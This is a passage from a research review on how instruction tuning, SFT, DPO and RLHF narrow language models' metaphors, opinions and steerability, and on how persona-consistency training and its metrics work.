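To find out which, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general instruction examples and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 concerned time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, and the researchers left out images that might influence the answers on those topics. The tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors about each of the five. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of its metaphors. Time was usually a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map, while no image strongly dominated for hope. A different sentence pattern produced similar but weaker preferences. Since the tuning examples taught the format but not these images, Llama almost certainly learned the associations in pretraining.

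Next, Fortier and colleagues added a single metaphor for each topic to the training set. The share of the added image afterwards was 48% to 92% if it had already been the most common, but only 1% to 12% if it had been the sixth most common. The models did not adopt food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, at all. They conclude that SFT can amplify convergence in proportion to how common an image already was, but cannot introduce it.

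Their most direct evidence comes from base models without any tuning. When the prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 8B produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, time was a river in 87% of its metaphors. Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B preferred a thief, at 85% and 76%. (Why an assistant's manner should have this effect belongs with the default assistant character, a later subject.)

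Time was the most extreme of the five topics. For the other four, the most common image made up 16% to 56% of a model's metaphors after the greeting, and about a third on average. Some of the variety without the greeting also came from disordered writing. Base models often didn't follow the expected sentence pattern, which made their images hard to identify automatically, and Llama once described nostalgia as "a form of schizophrenia". The greeting may have made the models more competent as well as more uniform.

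### Branching factor and nudging

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found a related effect on a wider set of tasks, including exam questions, news writing and stories. They measured the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens a model has to choose from. For an answer of N tokens it is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

BF = exp(H(Y₁, …, Y_N) / N)

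In the Llama models tested, the tuned version's branching factor was typically two to five times lower than the base model's. At the start of an answer, tuning could reduce it from 12 to 1.2. These differences compound with each token, so over 20 tokens a branching factor of 2.4 corresponds to about 40 million equally likely continuations, and a branching factor of 1.2 to about 38. Tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

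How much SFT and DPO each contributed varied by model. In story writing, SFT lowered the branching factor of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model by 42%, and DPO lowered it by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 15% and 26%.

The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in base models as well as tuned ones. To see whether this was an effect of tuning, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens. The branching factor rose sharply, then generally fell again as the model wrote its own continuation. So a base model becomes more predictable as it conditions on its own words, and tuning lowers the branching factor throughout the answer.

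That decline happens within a single answer, so it isn't evidence that pretraining narrows the range of views. For example, a model's first word might randomly determine which side of the compulsory voting debate it argues, and the rest of the answer might then be predictable. The branching factor would be low for most of the answer, but a hundred answers would still split evenly between the two sides. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish early branching from branching spread throughout an answer, or different ideas from different wordings of the same idea.

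Yang and colleagues' nudging experiment is more relevant to latent convergence. The Llama-3-70B base model wrote most of each answer, but whenever its top choice for the next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most nudges came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. They conclude that tuning mainly steers a model towards opening words, such as "Sure", that lead into predictable text the base model could already produce.

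This shows that a base model can be highly predictable once an answer has begun in a certain way, but a tuned model supplied the words at the points where the base model was least certain. On a contested question, one of those words might be "yes" or "no", in which case the tuned model would have determined the answer's stance as well as its style. The fixed greeting in the metaphor experiment is a cleaner test because it contains nothing about time or rivers.

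### How far the metaphors generalise

The case for latent convergence has some gaps, several of them visible in its own data. In one condition, Fortier and colleagues gave base models three clichéd metaphors, such as love as a battlefield, instead of a greeting. Later they changed the examples and kept the task the same. With a different set of well-known metaphors, Llama compared time to a river in 82% of its answers and to a thief in 17%. With less conventional examples, it used the river in 27% of its answers, while 71% used neither image and were spread over 26 others. Nature-themed examples produced images such as mist, seeds and fog.

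The base model's narrowness therefore depends heavily on what the prompt implies about the writer. This fits the idea that pretraining text is narrow in some contexts, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that next-token training generally narrows the range of views.

The model's favourite images also differed between prompting and tuning. After the greeting, the base Llama model most often described nostalgia as a time machine, language as a bridge and hope as a light. After the format-only tuning, the most common images were a photograph, a map and a compass. Only the river and the shadow remained the most common images for their topics. Tuning seems to select among several latent favourites, as Fortier and colleagues suggest, rather than simply reveal one. For opinions, which favourite tuning selects could matter as much as how strongly the model prefers it.

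The claim that SFT can't introduce a favourite is too strong, because an implausible metaphor about time took hold once the training set contained five to seven copies of it. Those copies made up less than 1% of roughly a thousand examples, although the model was trained on the full set more than ten times. Fortier and colleagues reply that even one copy is a generous test, because models converge on many answers that never occur in their tuning data. This is a fair defence of latent convergence as one cause, but it doesn't rule out teaching by repetition. An argument or phrase that a teacher model uses habitually could recur far more than seven times in an instruction set of two million examples.

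In a repeat of the experiment that updated all the model's weights (the main runs trained only a small add-on), adding one food metaphor per topic made the answers more varied, even though the model never used the food images. The favourite image's average share fell from 43% to 26%, and the photograph's share for nostalgia fell from 79% to 32%. Fortier and colleagues suggest that diversifying the tuning data might not directly solve the problem. These figures are evidence against that, at least for prompts that match the added examples.

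It is also unclear what kind of pretraining text the favourites come from. In preliminary work, Fortier and colleagues found that an image's frequency in the pretraining text does not by itself predict convergence. They suggest that Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge, may have had more assistant-like examples in its pretraining data. All three of their base models came out in 2024 or later, when text from the web could already include chatbot output. If the greeting works because a base model was trained on thousands of chatbot answers that begin that way, the model is reproducing the effects of tuning on earlier models. Pretraining would then still contain the narrowing, but only because the post-training of those earlier models had put it into the text.

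Fortier and colleagues used five topics and a form of writing in which cliché is common, and they ran the tuning experiments on one base model. The largest gap is in subject matter, because none of the prompts in the metaphor experiments asked for an opinion. Writers openly disagree about compulsory voting in a way they don't about describing time as a river, and the text around a statement often shows which side its author is on. The metaphor experiments therefore don't show whether a base model would keep producing both sides after a greeting or switch to balanced surveys of the debate because helpful people on the internet tend to write them.

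### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The cleanest test would control the pretraining text. Researchers could invent a dispute, such as whether a fictional town should charge a toll on its bridge, and add thousands of texts about it to a corpus free of chatbot output. Essays and letters would split evenly on the toll, while 80% of answers on question-and-answer pages would favour it. The researchers would train a base model on this corpus, then tune it on instruction examples that never mention the toll or any similar dispute. The table gives the share of answers in favour of the toll that each explanation predicts.

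| Source of the narrowing | Base model, essay opening | Base model, question-and-answer opening | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context in the training text | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Imperfect learning of rare answers | about 50% | above 80% | about the same as the base model |
| Tuning | 50% | 80% | well above 80%, or a new default |

Real results would probably mix these patterns, but the gaps between the columns would show how much each source contributes. A second corpus with chatbot transcripts added would show how much of the narrowing a base model inherits from earlier assistants. A second tuning set, in which people argue both sides of other disputes, would show whether varied demonstrations can widen the range of views on a question they don't cover.

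Researchers could run a less expensive version of this experiment with the published Olmo 3 checkpoints. They could ask the base model about compulsory voting after a helpful greeting, after the opening of a letter to a newspaper, and with no introduction, then label the coherent answers by stance and do the same for the SFT checkpoint. If the greeting alone turned most of the base model's answers into balanced surveys, SFT would have had little left to narrow on that question. If, after the greeting, the base model still argued for compulsory voting in some answers and against it in others, but the SFT checkpoint did not, the SFT demonstrations would be the more likely cause of the narrowing.

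## How one-sided training affects the positions a model can take

Researchers first measured the default opinions of tuned models, and later tested whether the training that narrows those opinions also makes it harder to prompt the models to take other positions.

### The default opinions of tuned models

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter, then compared these probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups. Their score is 1 when the two distributions match. When the answer options form an ordered scale, a mismatch between neighboring options lowers the score less than one between distant options.

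OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.774 for similarity to liberals and 0.773 for similarity to conservatives. The tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.683, so it matched both groups less well but was relatively closer to liberals. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, which lowers the score. Suppose 60% of a group favour compulsory voting. A model that says yes half the time scores 0.90 for that group, while one that says yes 99% of the time scores only 0.61, even though it picks the side most of the group prefers. Santurkar and colleagues also compared text-davinci-003 with each group's most common answers, and by that measure it was close to liberals and moderates. They call it almost a caricature of those groups, with 99% approval of Joe Biden.

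"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested whether describing one of 22 groups in the prompt would steer models toward that group's views. Most models then matched the group somewhat better, but the improvement was about the same for every group, so the models still matched some groups better than others. The effect of tuning is hard to isolate because the companies had published little about how they trained these models, and AI21's tuned model behaved much like its base models.

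Later studies have repeatedly found this lean to the left. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven instruction-tuned models in 14 languages and reports a shift towards libertarian-left positions as models get larger. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also reports a libertarian-left default in larger tuned models, but cautions that this doesn't prove every model has a stable ideological preference.

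Some of a model's political lean predates tuning. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stances on eight policy issues with the stances in their training text. The Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its tuned versions, and its stances correlated with those in its pretraining text at about 0.9. The SFT data contained less political text, but it had more than six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with fewer than two in the pretraining text. A correlation over eight issues can't show what caused the lean. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which used US Supreme Court cases, reports no significant correlation between models' leanings and their post-training data.

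Training experiments give firmer evidence that tuning can change a model's default position. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned the same base models on two instruction sets and classified the stances of the models' answers during training. During SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, the neutral share of a small Llama model's answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. During SFT on Alpaca, the neutral share barely changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points.

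Bhatia and colleagues found that preference optimisation on a standard dataset changed stances little, and they attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers taking nearly the same positions. Some changes were larger, however, and one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found that training two models towards left or right views moved their opinions in five languages. Training towards the right moved them further, because they had started on the left.

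### A controlled test with two reasonable answers

A model that takes one side by default may still be able to take the other. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of a disagreement and tested throughout training whether they could still take the other.

The questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each has two reasonable answers, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural difference from the psychologist Geert Hofstede: hierarchy, individualism, tolerance of uncertainty, competition, long-term thinking and indulgence. Each dimension has opposing sides, such as individualism and collectivism.

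For each dimension, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model towards each side, for twelve copies per model. They trained each copy on between 219 and 254 questions, always favouring the answer from the same side, and presented each question in both answer orders, three times. They held back every question about work or family and a third of the questions on other topics. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant, so its results show the effect of further one-sided training, not what the first round of tuning removes from a base model.

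Three tests share the same held-back questions and differ in what they ask of the model:

- The default test gives the question and its two answers, and asks for the answer the model would normally give.
- The steering test adds a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and orders the model to follow it even against its own preference.
- The recognition test states the same principle but asks only which answer fits it better.

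A question counts as steerable, or as recognised, only if the model picks the right answer for both sides. A model that picked at random would succeed on 25% of questions, and one that gave the same answer whatever the principle would succeed on none.

### The trained side becomes the default

Before training, the default score averaged 50% because every dimension was counted once in each direction. After SFT, Llama chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions. SFT should produce this result when every demonstration for a question gives the same answer.

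Llama learned something more general than the answers to the 240 questions it was trained on. It chose the trained side 99% of the time on work and on family, two topics absent from training. This happened in all twelve copies, including those whose starting model had favoured the opposite side.

The new default also appeared in free text, although the training had used only multiple choice. Dierking and colleagues removed the two answer choices, asked the model to explain its view in a few sentences, and had another language model rate the reply from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced. In the table's third column, 7 means complete agreement with the trained side. In the last column, the model was told to take the opposing side, and 7 means complete agreement with that side.

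| Llama-3.1 during SFT | Steerable questions (multiple choice) | Default in free text | Instructed to take the opposing side (free text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| After 48 updates | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| After 1,314 updates | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

### Steering towards the other side

Llama's steerability in multiple choice fell to 27% after 48 updates, about a tenth of one pass through its training examples. By the end of training, it chose the trained side on nearly every question, whichever side the instruction named. The result was as bad on questions about work and family.

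Steerability declined later and much less in free-text answers than in multiple-choice answers. After 1,314 updates, the model almost never picked the opposing answer from a list, but its free-text answers still leaned slightly towards the opposing side when it was told to take that side. Instructions to argue for the trained side worked as well as before. With GPT-4.1 mini, free-text steerability stayed high for most of SFT and dropped only at the last two checkpoints, in a sample of 75 answers per checkpoint.

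The multiple-choice figures could in principle be an artefact, because training used whole sentences as answers while the test reads the probabilities of the letters A and B. In three copies, those letters had almost no probability left by the end of training. However, no more than 0.9% of questions were steerable even in the six copies that still gave the letters at least 80% of the probability. The SFT loss for Llama and Gemma was also unusual because it compared only the two supplied answers with each other, whereas ordinary SFT raises the probability of one text against all others. GPT-4.1 mini was tuned through OpenAI's service with the ordinary loss and also became harder to steer.

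### RLHF, DPO and disagreement among raters

The difference between losing the range of views in default answers and losing steerability was clearest with DPO. GPT-4.1 mini's default answers became almost completely one-sided at every KL weight from λ = 2 down to λ = 0.05. Steerability stayed above 80% at λ = 2 but fell below 25% at λ = 0.05. A model with a one-sided default can therefore still follow instructions to take the other side, if training keeps it close enough to its starting point.

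In the RLHF runs on Llama, where a smaller λ gave the reward more influence, the share of default answers on the trained side rose from 52% at λ = 0.2 to 69% at λ = 0.05 and about 90% or more at most smaller values. Multiple-choice steerability fell at every λ, and faster when λ was small. Free-text steerability did not follow that order. The runs at λ = 0.1 ended with an average steering score of 4.31 over both sides, lower than the 5.38 at λ = 0.001.

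A likely reason is the unusual training. Dierking and colleagues computed both the reward and the KL penalty from the relative probabilities of the two supplied answers, so the objective did not constrain the rest of the model's output. At λ = 0.1, the final models gave the letters A and B a combined 13% of the next-token probability, and the rating model classified only 69% of their free-text answers as valid attempts. Some of the steerability loss under RLHF may therefore reflect general damage to the models.

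Dierking and colleagues imitated disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions before fitting the reward model. The table shows the share of default answers that took the majority's side.

| KL weight | No labels reversed | 25% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.2 | 52% | 58% | 47% |
| λ = 0.001 | 92% | 93% | 70% |

Reversing a quarter of the labels did not change the result under strong pressure. The reward models generalised from the majority of labels and preferred the majority's side on 83% to 100% of held-out questions, so the reversed labels had almost no effect on the training signal.

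With 45% reversed, the reward models usually scored the two answers within 0.01 of each other. When λ is 0.001, even a gap of 0.01 produces a large preference, because the reward formula multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The default still stopped at 70%, probably because the small gaps favored different sides on different questions. By the published scores, these reward models preferred the majority's side on about two-thirds of held-back questions. When raters are split almost evenly, a model can thus express both sides across a set of questions, even if it takes a firm position on each one.

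### Failing to recognise the other answer

A model that doesn't follow an instruction may be unable to tell which answer the instruction calls for, or it may be able to tell but give the other answer. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures, and use the recognition test to separate them. In Llama, recognition fell from 76% to 11% over SFT, and steerability fell with it. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. On a smaller group of questions, the model identified the opposing answer but didn't give it, which fits a "won't" failure.

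The test does not show that the rest is an inability. A model that had forgotten what collectivism means and guessed would pass about 25% of the time, and Llama passed 11%. A score that far below chance suggests that it usually gave the same answer for both principles. Training had rewarded it hundreds of times for choosing one side when given a question and two answers. The recognition test uses the same format, so the habit may have overridden the new task. The free-text results also count against an inability, because a model that can still lean towards a view in its own words must have kept some idea of what the view is.

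Steering does not strictly require recognition either. Before training, 88% of questions were steerable but only 76% were recognised, so the model followed both principles on at least 12% of questions without passing the recognition test.

Changes in recognition and steerability differed more when Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment with Pew survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposite majority views. After training towards one group, Llama's steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but its recognition rose from 13% to 33%. The two measures are linked in the cultural questions, but the survey results make it hard to treat lost recognition as the general cause of lost steerability.

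### Recognition tuning

Dierking and colleagues next trained the twelve collapsed Llama copies further on recognition alone. In each example, the model was given a principle and had to pick which of two answers fitted it. Both sides were represented equally, and no example required the model to adopt a principle.

Recognition on held-back questions rose from 11% to 94%, and steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%, which is higher than before any of the training. Most of the recovery took a small number of updates. On average, the default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions, but it fell to 35% in one copy trained towards short-term thinking. On the political survey questions, steerability rose from 31% to 66% while the default stayed at 90%.

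This is good evidence that one-sided training had not erased the opposing views. If it had, a few examples would hardly have been enough to teach them again on topics absent from both rounds of training. More likely, training had broken the connection between an instruction and knowledge that was still in the weights. The result also means a developer can repair steerability without giving up a chosen default.

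Dierking and colleagues point out that the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, and both ask for the answer that matches a stated principle. The repair may therefore have come from teaching the model to pay attention to the principle again, rather than from anything special about recognition. Free text is a harder test because its prompt is different, and there the average score for following an instruction rose to 6.63 for both sides, above the 6.28 before training. However, only 87% of the free-text answers were valid, and in one copy only 21% were. Each result also comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much it would vary if repeated.

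A better control would train the model to match answers to principles on one dimension, such as hierarchy, and test whether it can be steered on another, such as collectivism. If this training restored the model's ability to argue for collectivism, the examples could not have re-taught collectivism, and the best explanation for why the model lost that ability would be a general habit of ignoring instructions.

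*The Neutral Mask* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence that tuning can leave views in place. Its experiments shifted a model's internal activations along directions associated with partisan language. In the base model, this produced either dismissive rhetoric about diversity programmes or advocacy for them, depending on the direction. In the tuned model, a partisan score computed from the activations changed by the same amount as in the base model, but the text stayed balanced. Partisan structure therefore survived tuning, although it no longer determined what the model wrote. However, the experiments changed activations rather than prompts, and the tuned model might well have written either kind of text if a user had asked for it.

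### How far this applies to deployed assistants

Dierking and colleagues chose the extreme case of training on one value so that they could attribute any loss to the training, and they say that it isn't meant to describe deployed models. Ordinary post-training mixes many aims, and most of its examples have nothing to do with contested values. Many of the examples also reward following instructions, including instructions to write from a given point of view, which probably protects steerability in the same way that recognition tuning restored it.

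The WildChat results also suggest that assistant training often pushes models towards neutrality rather than towards one side, so the closest equivalent of a trained side may be a balanced survey of views. None of these studies trained a model to give balanced answers and then measured how well it could still argue for or against compulsory voting when asked.

Comparisons of released models give some reason for concern. Dierking and colleagues cite a study by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks. But tuning changes many things at once, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of favouring particular views.

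## How models are trained to stay in character

The one-sided training in those experiments rewarded a particular view. Training for persona consistency rewards agreement with a description, whatever views the description contains, so in principle it could make every persona steadier and keep them all different. Whether it does so depends on what the training objective compares each reply with. (Developers also train the default assistant's own character to be steady, which is a later subject.)

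### Persona sentences and contradiction penalties

Early neural chatbots often contradicted their assigned personas. *Dialogue Language Model with Large-Scale Persona Data Engineering* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit comments. Its persona had a husband who taught at a middle school, but when asked whether it was married, DialoGPT replied that it was still single.

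Researchers first tried to make models stay in character by using better training data. In 2018, Saizheng Zhang and colleagues released PERSONA-CHAT, a set of conversations between crowdworkers who each played a character described in a few sentences. Developers put those sentences before the conversation and train the model to predict the next reply. They use the ordinary next-token loss, which rewards consistency only because the crowdworkers mostly stayed in character.

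Later methods targeted contradictions directly. In 2019 Sean Welleck and colleagues published a dataset for training natural language inference (NLI) classifiers on dialogue. Reranking uses such a classifier without changing the chatbot. The chatbot writes several candidate replies, and the system demotes those that the classifier labels as contradicting a persona sentence. Unlikelihood training changes the chatbot by showing it contradictory replies as examples of what to avoid. The usual loss for a token with probability p is −log p, which falls as p rises. For a token in an unwanted reply, the loss is −log(1 − p), which rises from 0.1 when p is 0.1 to 2.3 when p is 0.9, so training pushes the probability down.

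Hong and colleagues made the training data much larger. They trained a model to extract facts such as "I like swimming" from what people write, applied it to Reddit comments, and pre-trained a chatbot on 470 million utterances with the extracted personas attached. To measure consistency, they compared each reply with every persona fact, scoring +1 if the reply entailed the fact, −1 if it contradicted it, and 0 otherwise.

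Pre-training with personas raised the consistency score from 10.7 to 49.5, but the chatbot contradicted its persona about as often as before, in 5.8% of replies compared with 5.3%. The whole gain came from replies that restated or implied something in the persona, which rose from 11.6% to 42.7% of all replies.

The wording became slightly less varied, as distinct-1 fell from 3.76% to 3.33% and distinct-2 from 19.42% to 17.65%. But when Hong and colleagues fine-tuned both versions on PERSONA-CHAT, the version with persona pre-training had a slightly lower distinct-1 and a higher distinct-2. This is weak evidence that persona pre-training reduces variety, and it covers only variety in wording.

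### Rewards for a whole conversation

A chatbot can stay in character for one reply but lose its persona over twenty. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) wanted to simulate people for training and testing other AI systems. They found that simulated patients with depression tended to act as if they were cured after a few turns of therapy. In earlier work on AI tutors, a simulated student readily switched to whatever learning style was easiest to teach.

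They defined three measures of consistency. Each relies on a judge, a larger language model (Llama-3.1-70B) that returns J = 1 if two pieces of text are consistent and J = 0 if they aren't. For a persona description P and a character's lines r₁ … r_T:

prompt-to-line = (1/T) · Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) · Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), for t from 2 to T and every earlier line i

Q&A = (1/(TK)) · Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

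Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the description. Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that conflict with none of the character's earlier lines. Because of the minimum, one conflict fails a line. For Q&A consistency, the judge writes K multiple-choice questions about the persona, with answers aₖ taken from the description. The character answers them during the conversation, and âₜₖ is its answer to question k at turn t.

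The measures can disagree widely. In open-ended conversation, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.99 for line-to-line consistency but only 0.62 for prompt-to-line. One simulated man was described as having grown up in Wisconsin and working at a brewery, but he said he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue. He then told a coherent story about his rescues, which a reward for line-to-line consistency alone would have scored highly.

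All three measures can serve as rewards, but Abdulhai and colleagues used only prompt-to-line consistency in their training experiments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, in the following steps:

1. The model plays the simulated person in a conversation with a second language model, which doesn't change during training.
2. The judge scores each of the person's lines against the description, which gives a reward between 0 and 1 at every turn.
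3. PPO estimates whether each line led to more reward than expected, then makes better lines more likely and worse lines less likely. It limits how far one update can move the probabilities.
4. The updated model holds new conversations, and the cycle repeats.

The training is "multi-turn" because PPO treats each line as one action and uses the entire conversation so far as input. It can therefore penalise a line for problems it causes later, such as when a patient announces a recovery at turn 3 and must stay consistent with it until turn 20.

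The three tasks were open-ended conversation between characters with long biographies, lessons for students with 27 different learning styles, and therapy sessions for patients with 100 different conditions. PPO scored higher on every task than the untrained model, SFT, and KTO, a method that learns from a fixed set of answers labelled good or bad.

| Task | Prompt-to-line score before training | Gain from PPO | Implied score after PPO |
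|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended conversation | 0.62 | 58.5% | 0.98 |
| Student | 0.82 | 20.6% | 0.99 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 37.6% | 0.90 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. It is approximate because the final comparison used new conversations. The abstract reports that the method "reduces inconsistency by over 55%", but that figure seems to be the percentage rise in the consistency score. A rise from 0.62 to 0.98 would remove about 95% of the inconsistency.

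These gains are large, but the test closely resembled the training. It used the same measure as the reward, and its personas came from the existing set. Human ratings of ten conversations supported the result. On prompt-to-line consistency, the judge agreed with human raters between 75% and 90% of the time, depending on the task. Pairs of human raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time overall, so people evidently differ on what staying in character requires.

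Abdulhai and colleagues mention that RLHF often makes language less varied, but they do not report how varied the wording, meaning or stance was before and after their own training, either within a persona or between personas. There is a good argument that the training helps preserve variety. If simulated patients with different conditions all turn cheerful after five turns, they have converged on the default assistant's manner, so a reward for continuing to show their conditions would also keep them different from one another.

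In one published example, however, a simulated social work student received a perfect score for five lines that all say, in slightly different words, that food connects people. Three of them repeat a phrase about bridging cultural gaps. Her biography also includes street art, yoga, the poems of Pablo Neruda and her work with undocumented immigrants, but the measure gives no credit for mentioning any of these.

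### Changed and qualified opinions

Suppose a persona is described as supporting compulsory voting. In conversation she hears that fines fall hardest on the poor, and she replies, "You've persuaded me, I'd make it voluntary." A human reader would see a reasonable person changing her mind, but the judge that scores prompt-to-line consistency receives only her description and that line, not the argument that persuaded her, so it should score the line 0.

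Line-to-line consistency does take the conversation into account, but the formula ignores the reason for a change of view, so it doesn't distinguish a considered change of mind from a lapse. Suppose the persona states a view on compulsory voting in each of ten turns. If she supports it for five turns, then changes her mind at the sixth and keeps her new view to the end, every line from the sixth onwards conflicts with the first, and her score is 4/9. If she instead opposes it by mistake at the sixth turn and then goes back to supporting it, the sixth line conflicts with the earlier ones and the last four conflict with the sixth, so her score is again 4/9.

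Qualified opinions are a subtler problem. If the same persona says that voting should be compulsory in national elections only, a classifier might label this a contradiction of her description or neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues' scoring counts anything short of a contradiction as consistent, so a neutral label would not lower her score. If a developer used Hong and colleagues' consistency score as a reward, the qualified reply would score 0 and a flat restatement of her description would score 1, so training would discourage nuance even if the classifier never made a mistake.

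Real judges make mistakes, including on lines that add depth to a character. One simulated patient attributed his successes to luck and avoided praise. He told the therapist that his father had also played down his accomplishments, so he had never learned to take credit for his successes. The judge labelled this line inconsistent, although it explains the trait. In another conversation, the judge wrote that three of a student's questions fitted his learning style but labelled all three as contradictions, and the student's score for the conversation was 0.4.

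Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that their approach "may in fact penalize justified shifts in tone or perspective". Neither they nor Hong and colleagues tested it directly. For a simple test, researchers could write matched sets of lines in which a persona repeats a view, qualifies it, gives it up after a good argument, or reverses it for no reason, then compare the judge's labels with those of human readers. If the judge marked qualified views and justified changes as inconsistent much more often than people did, training on its scores would discourage personas from qualifying their views or changing them in response to good arguments.

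### Learning from real speakers

Another way to make a persona consistent is to train the model on what a real person said. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) turned public Zoom recordings of a US appeals court, a Virginia school board and a New Zealand district council into transcripts that name the speaker of every utterance. They fine-tuned three large models on these transcripts with ordinary next-token training, which has no explicit term for consistency. For half of the fine-tuned versions, the transcripts also tagged each utterance with its purpose, such as proposing a motion. The models then simulated whole meetings.

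To measure drift, Merrill and Srivastava trained a classifier on the real transcripts to identify the speaker, then compared its accuracy on the first and last tenths of each simulated meeting. For models given only a prompt describing each speaker, accuracy changed by an average of 0.128. Fine-tuning cut the average change to 0.080 and reduced drift in 12 of 18 comparisons (three models, three institutions, with and without tags). The largest improvements came from the appeals court, where the classifier's accuracy on one prompted model had shifted by 0.448.

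Fine-tuning also made the speakers easier to tell apart. Averaged over the institutions, the classifier identified the intended speaker in 11% to 20% of the prompted models' utterances, close to the rate expected from random guessing among six to eight people. After fine-tuning, it identified the speaker in 20% to 33%. In this case, the personas became both steadier and more distinct, presumably because the training data came from people who talk differently.

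The classifier, however, measures how speakers talk rather than their opinions. Merrill and Srivastava also measured how often a simulated speaker's vote agreed with what that speaker had said in the debate. Fine-tuning reduced this agreement in four of six comparisons. One Llama version dropped from 93% to 74%, while an untagged Qwen version rose from 31% to 58%. The estimates are noisy, and the model that judged the agreement matched the majority of human raters only 71% of the time. Still, fine-tuning can make a simulated councillor sound more like the real one while making the simulated councillor's votes less consistent with what they said in the debate.

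### Variation within and between personas

The earlier division of total variance into a part within personas and a part between them shows what consistency rewards leave out. If Y is 1 for an answer that supports compulsory voting and 0 for one that opposes it, and all personas are equally common, the law of total variance gives

Var(Y) = average of Var(Y | persona) + variance of E(Y | persona)

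Columns A to D show how often each of four invented personas supports compulsory voting, before training and after each of three possible kinds of training.

| Population | A | B | C | D | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Each settles on the side it favoured | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C settles on the other side | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
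| All settle on yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the reward is a persona's collision probability, the chance that it gives the same answer when asked twice. If it says yes with probability p, that chance is

p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

and p(1 − p) is exactly the persona's own variance. The average reward over the population is therefore 1 minus twice the variance within personas. Before training it is 0.6, and in all three trained populations it is 1. The variance between personas doesn't appear in the formula, so the reward is the same whether the four personas disagree or have become copies of each other.

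When a population contains only one persona, less variation in its answers to a repeated question means less diversity by definition, but this need not be true of a population with many personas. In the second row of the table, the population keeps all its variation even though each persona has lost its own. The between-persona figure can also mislead. In the third row, it is almost four times as high as before training, although C now argues for the side it used to oppose.

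The outcome of training should depend on whether the persona descriptions state a view on voting. If they do, a prompt-to-line reward preserves disagreement by giving the highest score only to personas that express their stated view. If the descriptions don't mention voting, a prompt-to-line reward with an accurate judge accepts any answer. A reward for self-agreement would still push each persona to commit to one side, usually the side it already slightly favours. For example, if a hundred such personas all inherited a default of answering in favour 70% of the time, each would move towards 100%. When they all reached it, the total variance of their answers would have fallen from 0.21 to 0, although no persona had contradicted its description.

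This is a deduction from the formula, and Abdulhai and colleagues didn't train on self-agreement. But it suggests looking for lost views on subjects that the descriptions leave open, which include most political questions even when the biography is long.

### Measuring steadiness and differentiation separately

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, proposed two measures that correspond closely to the two parts of the variance. A model plays 100 personas and, as each one, answers 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times per question. Let σ be the standard deviation of one persona's repeated answers to a question, and let τ be the standard deviation of the personas' average answers to it. Then

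robustness R = 1 / (average of σ over personas and questions)

susceptibility S = average of τ over questions

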